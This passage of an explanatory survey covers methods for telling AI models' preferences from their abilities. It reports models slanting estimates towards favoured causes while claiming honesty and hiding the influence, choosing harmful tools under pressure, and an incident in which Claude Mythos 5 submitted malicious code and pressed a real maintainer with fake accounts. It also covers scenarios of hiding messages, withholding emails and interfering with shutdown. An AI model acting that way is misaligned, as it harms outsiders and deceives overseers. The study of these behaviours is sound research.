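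The method also depends on listing every earlier step. A model that still fails when given the answers to all the listed steps may lack the final skill, or may need a step that nobody listed. The method also doesn't explain why the model got an earlier step wrong. If the sales agent reports the discrepancy correctly once the ledger's figures are in its prompt, it can compare the figures. It may have failed before because it couldn't fetch them, or because it simply didn't open the ledger.

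### Predicting a whole task from its parts

If a model can perform every part of a task on its own, we can estimate how well it should do on the whole. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* turns the difference between this estimate and actual performance into a score. In one of its tests, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the three to five blocks available. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

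1. They asked the model, as a separate task, to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many runs.
2. They simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors from that record to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two blocks that then seemed tallest.
3. They compared the average simulated tower with the towers the model actually built.

The score is

GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

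where "random" is the average height of a tower built from two blocks chosen by chance. With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill predicts 16.8 cm and it builds towers of 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 by doing as well as that skill allows. This deals with a problem that Arghal and colleagues point out, which is that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

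The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Developers have since replaced all of them. Most fell short of their predicted performance on at least some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it close to its predicted performance.

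A shortfall means the model did worse than its separately measured skills predict, so weakness in those skills can't explain it, though difficulty combining them could. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. They also walked the Gemini models through the measurements one at a time in a single long context. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, so context length didn't fully explain the shortfall. But walking a model through the steps also removes the need to decide when to move on, which is itself a skill.

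*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) also reports that, in a banking environment, models' basic skills explained only part of how well they carried out an agent's operations. Fixing individual steps had narrow effects that varied from case to case.

The score also can't distinguish a preference from a learned tendency. It measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and the researchers note that developers may have trained the models to keep outputs short or finish promptly. A model that favoured short runs would take fewer readings, and so would one that had learned to move on after a single reading. Some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block, so taking many readings can also be a habit. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and built a poor tower from the readings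 it had.

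## Experiments that change what is at stake

Extra help can show that the sales agent is able to check the ledger, but not why it usually skips the check. To test for a preference, its developers can keep the task equally difficult and change only who benefits from it or what happens afterwards. They might give the agent the same spreadsheet, ledger and tools in two sets of runs, telling it in the first set that the company will use the totals to pay bonuses and in the second that nobody will use them. If the agent checks the ledger in 60% of the first set and 5% of the second, inability alone can't explain the difference, because the check is equally hard in both.

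The agent might take "nobody will use them" as permission to skip the check, so the developers should try several versions of each message as well as a neutral rewording.

If the agent behaves the same way in both sets, there are several possible reasons:

| Why the stakes may make no difference | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't prefer either outcome | Measure its preference between them separately |
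| It overlooks or disbelieves the message | Ask a copy of the agent about the message |
| It is already doing its best and won't do worse | See whether telling it to try harder improves the result |
| Another aim, such as helping the user, matters more to it | Make the outcomes more different |
| It is following a habit | Remove the suspected cue |
| There are too few runs | Calculate the smallest difference the test could detect |

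### Accuracy when a preferred recipient would benefit

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, used this design on five leading models from two developers. They label the models A to E without naming them. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients in two ways. In one, the model repeatedly picked which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. In the other, it ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two methods gave almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

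In new conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice followed their earlier rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked lower. To measure this, the researchers repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. The number of attempts correlated with the rankings at 0.57 to 0.83.

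The advice is weaker evidence of a preference than these correlations suggest. Asking which recipient does more good is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, so any model with stable opinions about the recipients would answer both alike. A test of accuracy is more informative, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who benefits.

For that test, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A user asked for help with the last question of a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a particular recipient. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy for every recipient, then correlated it with the model's preferences:

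| Model | Correlation on 9,427 questions | Correlation on another 3,270 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C were more accurate when a recipient they preferred would benefit. Model D showed the reverse, but its result met the study's preregistered significance threshold only on the smaller set. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. With 72 recipients, a correlation needed a magnitude of at least about 0.26 to meet the threshold.

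These effects were small. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. Model C's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern. Preference also does not easily explain Model D's result, since the model was slightly more accurate for recipients it ranked lower.

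The researchers then tested the models as agents, using only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients. The agents attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and 16 from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, with five runs per task for each recipient. None of the models did significantly better for the recipients it preferred.

Slama and colleagues warn that these tests could have missed small effects, but they don't give the smallest effect the tests could detect. A standard approximation for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is

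2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs in each group. There were 1,325 runs per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If agents succeed half the time, the formula gives about 5 percentage points for GAIA and 10 for Cybench. These are rough figures, because the formula treats all runs as independent, and runs of the same task are not. But a difference of 0.6 points, like Model C's on BoolQ, would very probably have gone unnoticed. Detecting it would take around 109,000 runs in each group. The agent tests are therefore evidence against a large effect of preference, but not against a small one.

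### A null result with better controls

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report a more informative null result in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They found that urging models to try harder did not raise their scores on standard science, maths and coding benchmarks, perhaps because the models were already doing their best. BoolQ may have the same limitation. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used four writing tasks, including essays and grant abstracts, where the quality of a model's work could vary.

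They told each of seven models that it was writing for a competition, and that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own preference ranking. A panel of other models then compared the two texts without seeing which outcome went with which. The researchers also made three comparisons that did not depend on the model's own ranking:

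| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large effect is unlikely. The results for the appeal for effort show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. The results for the harmful outcomes show that text about what a sponsor would fund could affect the writing.

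Neither control is a perfect match, though. An appeal for effort is an instruction, and models can follow instructions without caring about an outcome. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, so the poorer writing could be a mild form of refusal. The models may also have doubted that an essay competition would save any lives. The result is good evidence that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes don't predict how hard it will work, but it doesn't rule out preferences that could affect its work.

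Making a model do worse may be easier than making it do better. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that discouraging prompts reliably reduced models' effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects.

### Estimates that move towards a good cause

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found much larger effects. They use "value leakage" for cases where a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. Their main experiment is a bet about a quantity that is hard to check:

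1. They asked a model to estimate a quantity, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and took its median answer as a threshold.
2. They asked again, adding that the user had a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above the threshold, the two would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one.
3. They swapped the causes, so that a low estimate would now help the good one.
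4. They counted how often the estimate fell on the side that helped the good cause.

Every prompt asked for the most accurate estimate possible. A model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates that actually land there, averaged over both versions of the bet, then

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Across nine such questions, the bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of estimates. Poor estimation can't explain the bias, because the question and the threshold were the same in both versions of the bet.

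The chains of thought suggest how the bias arose. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving its honest estimate. Qwen3.6 wrote openly that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

Bias shows up only across many runs, so the researchers measuring disclosure couldn't tell whether any single estimate was biased. They chose the assumption most favorable to the models and attributed as much of the bias as possible to runs that admitted it. For Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such runs accounted for much of the bias. For the Claude models, a large share could only have come from runs that denied being influenced. The researchers mostly read summaries of the closed models' reasoning, but in the full reasoning they read from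 Claude Opus 4.8, the model almost never acknowledged the bet's influence.

In another experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities and were then asked, in a new conversation, to choose at random between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 chose activities more often when it had rated them highly (a correlation of 0.82). When it could use a clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often saw the number before deciding which activity the number stood for. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The models rarely admitted in their chains of thought that a preference had decided the choice.

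In the third experiment, a user asked for research papers relevant to deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a duller one that paid more. One paper suggests that people can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of runs when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and the offer came from elsewhere. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 57.6% of its chains of thought when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 5.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models mentioned one in under 1%.

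### Persistence as a measure of effort

In an exploratory experiment in an appendix, Betley and colleagues tested whether preferences also affect an agent's effort. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They ran this 50 times per recipient and left out refusals. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation.

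Models made more attempts for recipients they liked more. The correlation between liking and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is based on only about 16 recipients, so the two lower ones could be due to chance. The researchers also stopped runs after 300 turns, which cut short 12.5% of Gemini's and made its most persistent behaviour look weaker than it was.

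Opus 4.8 and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, harder even than when the user named the same recipients. Liking the recipient therefore can't be the only cause of persistence. Making another attempt is also a simple kind of effort, and it doesn't show that a model would do a harder job more carefully.

### Why the two studies may differ

The BoolQ test and the donation bet differ most clearly in what a model has to do to help the outcome it prefers. In the bet, it only has to name another number, and nobody can easily show that the number is wrong. On BoolQ, it has to answer correctly, which it is presumably trying to do anyway, or give a wrong answer when a less preferred recipient would benefit from a correct one. A preference may be strong enough to shift a guess but too weak to make a model give a wrong answer. Slama and colleagues' results on donation advice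 fit this explanation too, since their strongest effects came from a question with no single right answer.

The stakes also differed more in the bet, because a good cause and a bad one are further apart than two recipients that may both seem worthwhile. Slama and colleagues also kept reasoning to a minimum, which left little opportunity to revise an answer towards a preferred result. But more reasoning doesn't always increase the bias. In the bet, three Claude Opus models were less biased at their maximum reasoning setting than at a lower one.

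Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models, and chose tasks partly because they produced a bias. The results are therefore good evidence that such biases exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers also looked for deliberate underperformance, another possible effect of a model's preferences, in tests of dangerous capabilities and did not find it in current models.

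### Whether a learned association could produce the bias

Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data, not the pursuit of a goal. A similar explanation might apply to the donation bet. In the simplest version, the words "good cause" would make large numbers more likely. Swapping the causes rules out that version, because the estimates fell when a low number would help the good cause.

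A model might still have learned a more complicated rule, which is to keep revising any answer that leads to something described as bad and to stop once the answer leads to something good. The effect doesn't depend on charity, since the bias was among the strongest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. This makes a rule about donations less likely, but a general rule about unpleasant consequences would still fit the results.

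The choices between activities are better evidence of a preference, because the models could reach the same result by different means. In one pair of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 used one rule for reading the clock when that rule selected the activity it had rated higher, and a different rule when the first would have selected the other activity. It is less clear what the models preferred. They may have been choosing what they considered best for the user. For Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, ratings of the user's welfare predicted the choices better than ratings of its own preferences did.

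Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled with different models' names. The agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models, most likely because they associated those names with quality and used them as a shortcut for judging the answers. Someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that the agents wanted those models to win.

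A devaluation test could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could leave the bet in the prompt but add that the friend has cancelled it and that nobody will donate, then see whether the estimates still move away from the side labelled "bad".

### Giving a model the means to do harm

A model that never does something harmful may lack the skill to do it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) removes this explanation by giving the model simulated tools that do the skilled part. In each of 5,874 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The prompt explains that both tools achieve the same result, warns the agent not to use the harmful one, and describes the damage it would do.

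The safe tool then returns errors, which are described as faults in the software's own systems, not the agent's mistakes. Meanwhile, messages put the agent under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The researchers measure how often the agent uses the harmful tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0% of cases.

Both tools take only a simple call to use, so choosing the harmful one doesn't show that an agent lacked the skill to use the safe one. But because the safe tool never works, the agent must either break a rule or leave the task unfinished. A high score could reflect a strong preference for finishing, or a learned pattern of trying the next tool after an error. Scores rose with pressure, which suggests that the stakes mattered, but the agent could also take a message about a deadline as an instruction to hurry.

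The researchers also gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, and o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the descriptions and warnings stayed the same. If o4-mini had been avoiding the damage itself, the new names should have made little difference. Much of its restraint seems to have been a learned response to alarming names, unless it relied on the names because it hadn't taken in the descriptions.

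### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its cybersecurity skills. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who was not involved in the test, to accept it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs.

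During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, it may have thought nothing was at stake for anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let one copy of the model continue and asked another copy about the maintainer.

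After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the test's limits. Yet the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

The effect of that section shows that the model could use information in the summary and could stop. An instruction usually changed its behaviour, while facts about who would be harmed did not. The model may have preferred completing its task so strongly that the harm made no difference. It may instead have learned to carry on with whatever plan was in its record, or it may have failed to connect what it knew about the maintainer with its next action. Across the models in these replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit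 reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments, and all the ones they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. This is reasonable evidence that the errors were not random, but a model that had learned to justify its current plan would also produce one-sided arguments.

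The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may not have thought anything real was at stake. Several newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment.

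Skill and opportunity also affected these rates. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle, whereas the reasons in Claude Opus 5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 might therefore have attacked even more often if attacking had been easier.

Researchers could replay the incident with the challenge already solved to distinguish a preference for completing the task from a habit of continuing the plan. The attack would no longer help complete the task, so a model acting only on that preference should stop, while one following the plan in its record might continue.

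## Experiments that vary many features of the situation at once

An experiment that changes only the stakes can miss an effect that appears only in other wordings or settings. Researchers can instead vary many features at once, setting each at random and independently of the others. Suppose the sales agent's developers want to know how four features affect whether it skips the ledger check: whether the totals are in a table, whether skipping shortens the run, whether the ledger is already open, and whether the prompt mentions a deadline. If they toss a coin for each feature before each of 400 runs, each feature will be present in about 200 runs and absent from the rest, so they can use all 400 runs to estimate the effect of each feature. Four separate experiments would need about 1,600 runs for similar precision, and each would test its feature in only one setting.

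### The design of *Propensity Inference*

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study done at AISI, uses this design to examine "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. The paper avoids calling this behaviour "misaligned" because that would suggest the model's values differ from people's, when other explanations often fit.

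They built 11 environments. In one, the model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive sees, and it can hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. In another, it drafts emails and can fail to send one that opposes a purchase of computer chips, although the user has asked it to. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour. The researchers varied 12 factors, with a few gaps where a factor did not suit an environment:

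| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the model a goal | The prompt tells the model to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions |
| People in the scenario have a conflicting goal | The prompt encourages acting independently or consulting people |
| The company plans to replace or restrict an AI | The prompt suggests a way of reasoning |
| People will review the model's actions | The scenario contains more or less irrelevant material |
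| The unsanctioned action would achieve its effect | The date of the scenario |
| People can read the model's reasoning | The label for the model's written reasoning |

A strategic factor changes how much a model with a goal would gain from the unsanctioned action. The idea comes from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with almost any goal will have reason to seek certain means, such as staying in operation. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division of the factors as a judgement call.

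They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and the judge classed 21% as unsanctioned.

### Logistic regression and odds ratios

To separate the effects of the factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this formula the odds are e^(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂), so changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio.

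Suppose the sales agent's developers fit a regression and find that a table multiplies the odds of skipping the check by 9, while a shorter run multiplies them by 1.5. If the agent skips half of its checks when neither is present, the formula gives these rates:

| | Skipping saves no time | Skipping shortens the run |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 50% (odds of 1) | 60% (odds of 1.5) |
| Table | 90% (odds of 9) | 93% (odds of 13.5) |

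These invented results would suggest that the agent mostly follows a learned tendency and, to a lesser extent, a preference for finishing early. The shorter run adds ten percentage points in one row and three in the other, although its odds ratio is the same in both.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because the same difference in percentage points can be a large or a small change, depending on the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 5% makes a behaviour five times as common, while a rise from 50% to 54% makes it only slightly more common. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds in each case.

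But an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when the behaviour is rare. In a trial described in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, 73.8% of people with a fever took a malaria test when it was subsidised and 51% when it wasn't. The rate was 1.45 times as high with the subsidy, but the odds ratio was 2.7. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warn in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* that the two measures can differ substantially once an outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, treats an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. From the study's overall rate of 21%, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean an increase to about 28%, which is nearer 1.4-fold.

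### Why changes are more informative than raw rates

The raw rate of a behavior depends heavily on the scenario. Suppose a model interferes with its shutdown in 30% of runs. It may have a general tendency or preference to protect itself, or the scenario may be one that could push a model into almost anything, with nothing special about shutdown. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts that the threat in particular matters.

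Järviniemi and colleagues give a second example, in which a newly trained model interferes with shutdown less often than older ones. It may have become less inclined to protect itself, or less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. The difference would matter if something other than a shutdown threatened the model. A more direct test of self-protection would compare situations where interference can save the model with ones where it can't.

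### How tuning a scenario can mislead

Early versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to alter them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which is using the same data both to choose what to study and to test a claim about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an example from neuroscience. A treatment makes no overall difference to how often a group of neurons fire, so the researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet ones then seem to respond to the treatment by becoming more active. But some of them were quiet only by chance and would have moved back towards their usual level without any treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

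Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to replace the model. The model doesn't misbehave, so they try 20 rewordings until one produces misbehaviour in 10% of runs. When they delete the threat of replacement from that version, the rate falls to 2%, and they conclude that the model was protecting itself. But the rate might have fallen even if threats make no difference on average. The researchers chose the wording that happened to work best with the threat in place, so almost any change would probably lower the rate. If they had tuned the scenario without a threat, adding one might have lowered the rate too.

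Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each alteration on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This protection was incomplete because they sampled some settings far more often than others. A goal conflict was present in 75% of samples, while each of the three warnings against unwanted actions appeared in only 5%. Tuning therefore favoured the common settings, which could exaggerate the effects of goal conflicts and warnings. The researchers don't consider this a major problem. They also note that their precautions can't make the scenarios realistic, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

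### What the 12 factors explained

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit to the data. If S is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and T the improvement from all 12, then

strategic share = (S − N + T) / 2T

If S were 60, N 50 and T 100, the strategic share would be 110 / 200, or 55%. The formula averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add once the other factors are in the regression.

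The strategic factors' actual share was slightly over half across 17 models, most of which fell between 30% and 70%. The data on the other six models were inconclusive. The even split is hard to interpret, partly because, as UK AISI acknowledges, choosing other factors might have produced a different one. The split also describes only the variation that the regression explained. The researchers checked a few combinations of model and environment, where a larger regression with extra features explained about half of the predictable variation on average. The 12 factors alone often explained much less.

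The effects of individual factors are more useful. The largest came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, warning against unwanted actions, and encouraging independence or consultation. Giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either of these two factors clearly affected a model in a given environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The effects of threats were less consistent, and those of human review were even less consistent.

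Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear change in the strategic share as models became more capable. They did find that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on the chip-purchase environment. In that environment, the Claude 4.5 models almost never took the unsanctioned action unless there was a goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for confirmation instead of sending the email, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 weighed the user's request against a system prompt that told it to put business results first, then asked the user whether to go ahead, as a careful human assistant might.

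When the researchers left out the four environments where the behaviour was easiest to explain innocently, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The evidence that capable models misbehave strategically is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

Some of the unsanctioned behaviour may also reflect limited ability or carelessness. In one of the four omitted environments, the model had to review transcripts of its own copies for cheating and recommend whether the company should deploy the model. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in nearly every run. But many models failed to read all the transcripts, so they couldn't report any cheating in the ones they skipped. In another environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the test and refused to take part, and the judge counted that as a failure to report a security incident. Claude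 Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in 30% of the runs the researchers scanned for this.

### Sensitivity to strategic factors and preference

If a model hides messages more often when its assigned goal conflicts with the company's, that rules out a fixed habit of hiding messages whatever the context. It is also some evidence that the model prefers its assigned goal, since such a preference predicts the increase.

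Other explanations also predict this result. UK AISI suggests that the conflict may simply make the model more likely to notice that it can delete a message. The model may also have learned from fiction that AIs in conflict with their owners misbehave, and be continuing that pattern. When the goal comes from the system prompt, any preference the model has for it may last only as long as the prompt is present.

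The factor closest to a devaluation test is whether the unsanctioned action would work. In some runs, for example, the user was due to meet an email's recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not keep the information from the recipient. A model that acted only to stop the information getting through should have had less reason to withhold the email in those runs. This factor had a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded more to the striking parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions.

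This result deserves little weight. A calendar entry is easy to overlook, whereas the goal conflicts and threats often ran to several paragraphs, and the researchers did not systematically check whether the models understood that their actions would fail. A fairer comparison would state that the action would fail as prominently as it states the conflict, and would ask a copy of the model what the action would achieve.

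If the behavior reflects a preference, whether an action works should also matter more to a model that has a goal than to one without. The researchers ran an exploratory test for this interaction and found nothing significant, but estimates of interactions are much less precise than estimates for single factors. The regression also lacks the explicit model of decision-making that *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* calls for.

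### Item response theory

The regression shows which circumstances change a model's behaviour, but it has no separate term for the model's ability. Psychologists who design exams have long had one. In item response theory, the probability of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

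The slope a measures how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. More ability never lowers the chance of success. With a slope of 1, a person of ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 2, and 27% at difficulty 3.

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) infer each AI system's abilities, biases and unexplained noise from its own results on tasks with different demands. For example, if an agent reaches distant rewards on its right but misses equally distant ones on its left, that suggests a directional bias rather than weak navigation, which would affect both sides. Exam designers usually estimate abilities and difficulties together from many people's answers. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues object to using that approach for AI systems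 because a system's estimated ability could then change when someone added other systems to the comparison.

To test the method, one team designed 30 artificial agents and another had to describe them from their results alone. The descriptions were correct about 75% of the time, but the method failed to detect "fraudsters". These agents appeared to understand that a hidden object still exists, but they were only following a rule, such as going to where the reward was last visible. BERT's high scores similarly came from simple rules.

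### Success within a band

Unlike an ability, a propensity such as caution can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question a range of propensity levels that lead to success. For example, one question offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very reckless agent takes the 1% chance, and a fairly cautious one takes the certain $10. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk-averse, the researchers put this question's range between −3 and 1.

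Let θ now stand for the agent's propensity, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits of the band. The probability of success is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (u − l) / 2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

The first σ falls towards zero when the agent has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope a′ makes the edges of narrow bands steeper, which keeps the probability at each limit close to one half.

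For the band from −3 to 1 with a slope of 1, r is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and the divisor is about 0.93. At θ = 2, the first σ is almost exactly 1 and the second is 0.16, so the probability is 0.16 / 0.93, or about 0.17. The same calculation gives:

| Aversion to risk (θ) | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −3 (lower limit) | 0.54 |
| −1 (middle of the band) | 1 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

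If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that an agent can't have too much of the propensity, the formula becomes the one for ability. A band also distinguishes questions where a propensity makes no difference from questions that require an agent to be exactly neutral. Both kinds can have a band centered on zero, but it is unlimited for the first and very narrow for the second.

### Red and blue pots

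Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate bias with an agent that prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money. The red pot holds $100 in both of their questions, while the blue pot holds $101 in the first and $200 in the second. A slight preference for red is enough to make the agent fail the first question, but it would take a much stronger one to make it fail the second.

Suppose higher values of θ mean a stronger bias towards red, and the band is −3 to 0 for the first question and −3 to 2 for the second, with a slope of 1 for both. An agent with a bias of 1 would succeed about 14% of the time on the first question and 85% on the second. It can compare the amounts in both questions, but its bias matters more when less money is at stake.

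An agent that often misreads numbers might also do worse when the amounts are close. Researchers can distinguish it from the biased agent by swapping the colours so that the red pot holds more money. The biased agent will then nearly always succeed, while the careless one will do no better than before. This test separates bias from variance, as discussed earlier, but here the direction of the bias is known.

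The formula assumes that an agent in the middle of the band always succeeds. If a question is hard, an agent may fail it for lack of ability, which could distort the estimate of its propensity. The researchers therefore used easy multiple-choice questions to measure four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", a readiness to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's band from written rules.

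They then used system prompts to push 12 models towards different points on each scale, from −3 to 3. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. But Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached only −0.18, slightly on the cautious side, even when the prompt pushed it as far as possible towards giving opinions on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers could not tell whether it resisted the prompt or lacked the ability to follow it. Separating capability from propensity on easy questions doesn't solve this problem, because adopting a propensity on request is also a skill. Asking the model to answer as a boastful character in a story, or giving it a few examples to copy, would show whether it could produce such answers.

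### Whether propensities improve prediction

If propensities help explain failures, information about them should help predict which questions a model will get wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six existing benchmarks, including questions from the LSAT and SAT. They trained a program to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. One version used 18 ratings of the abilities the question required, and the other also used the question's bands for risk, introversion and ultracrepidarianism.

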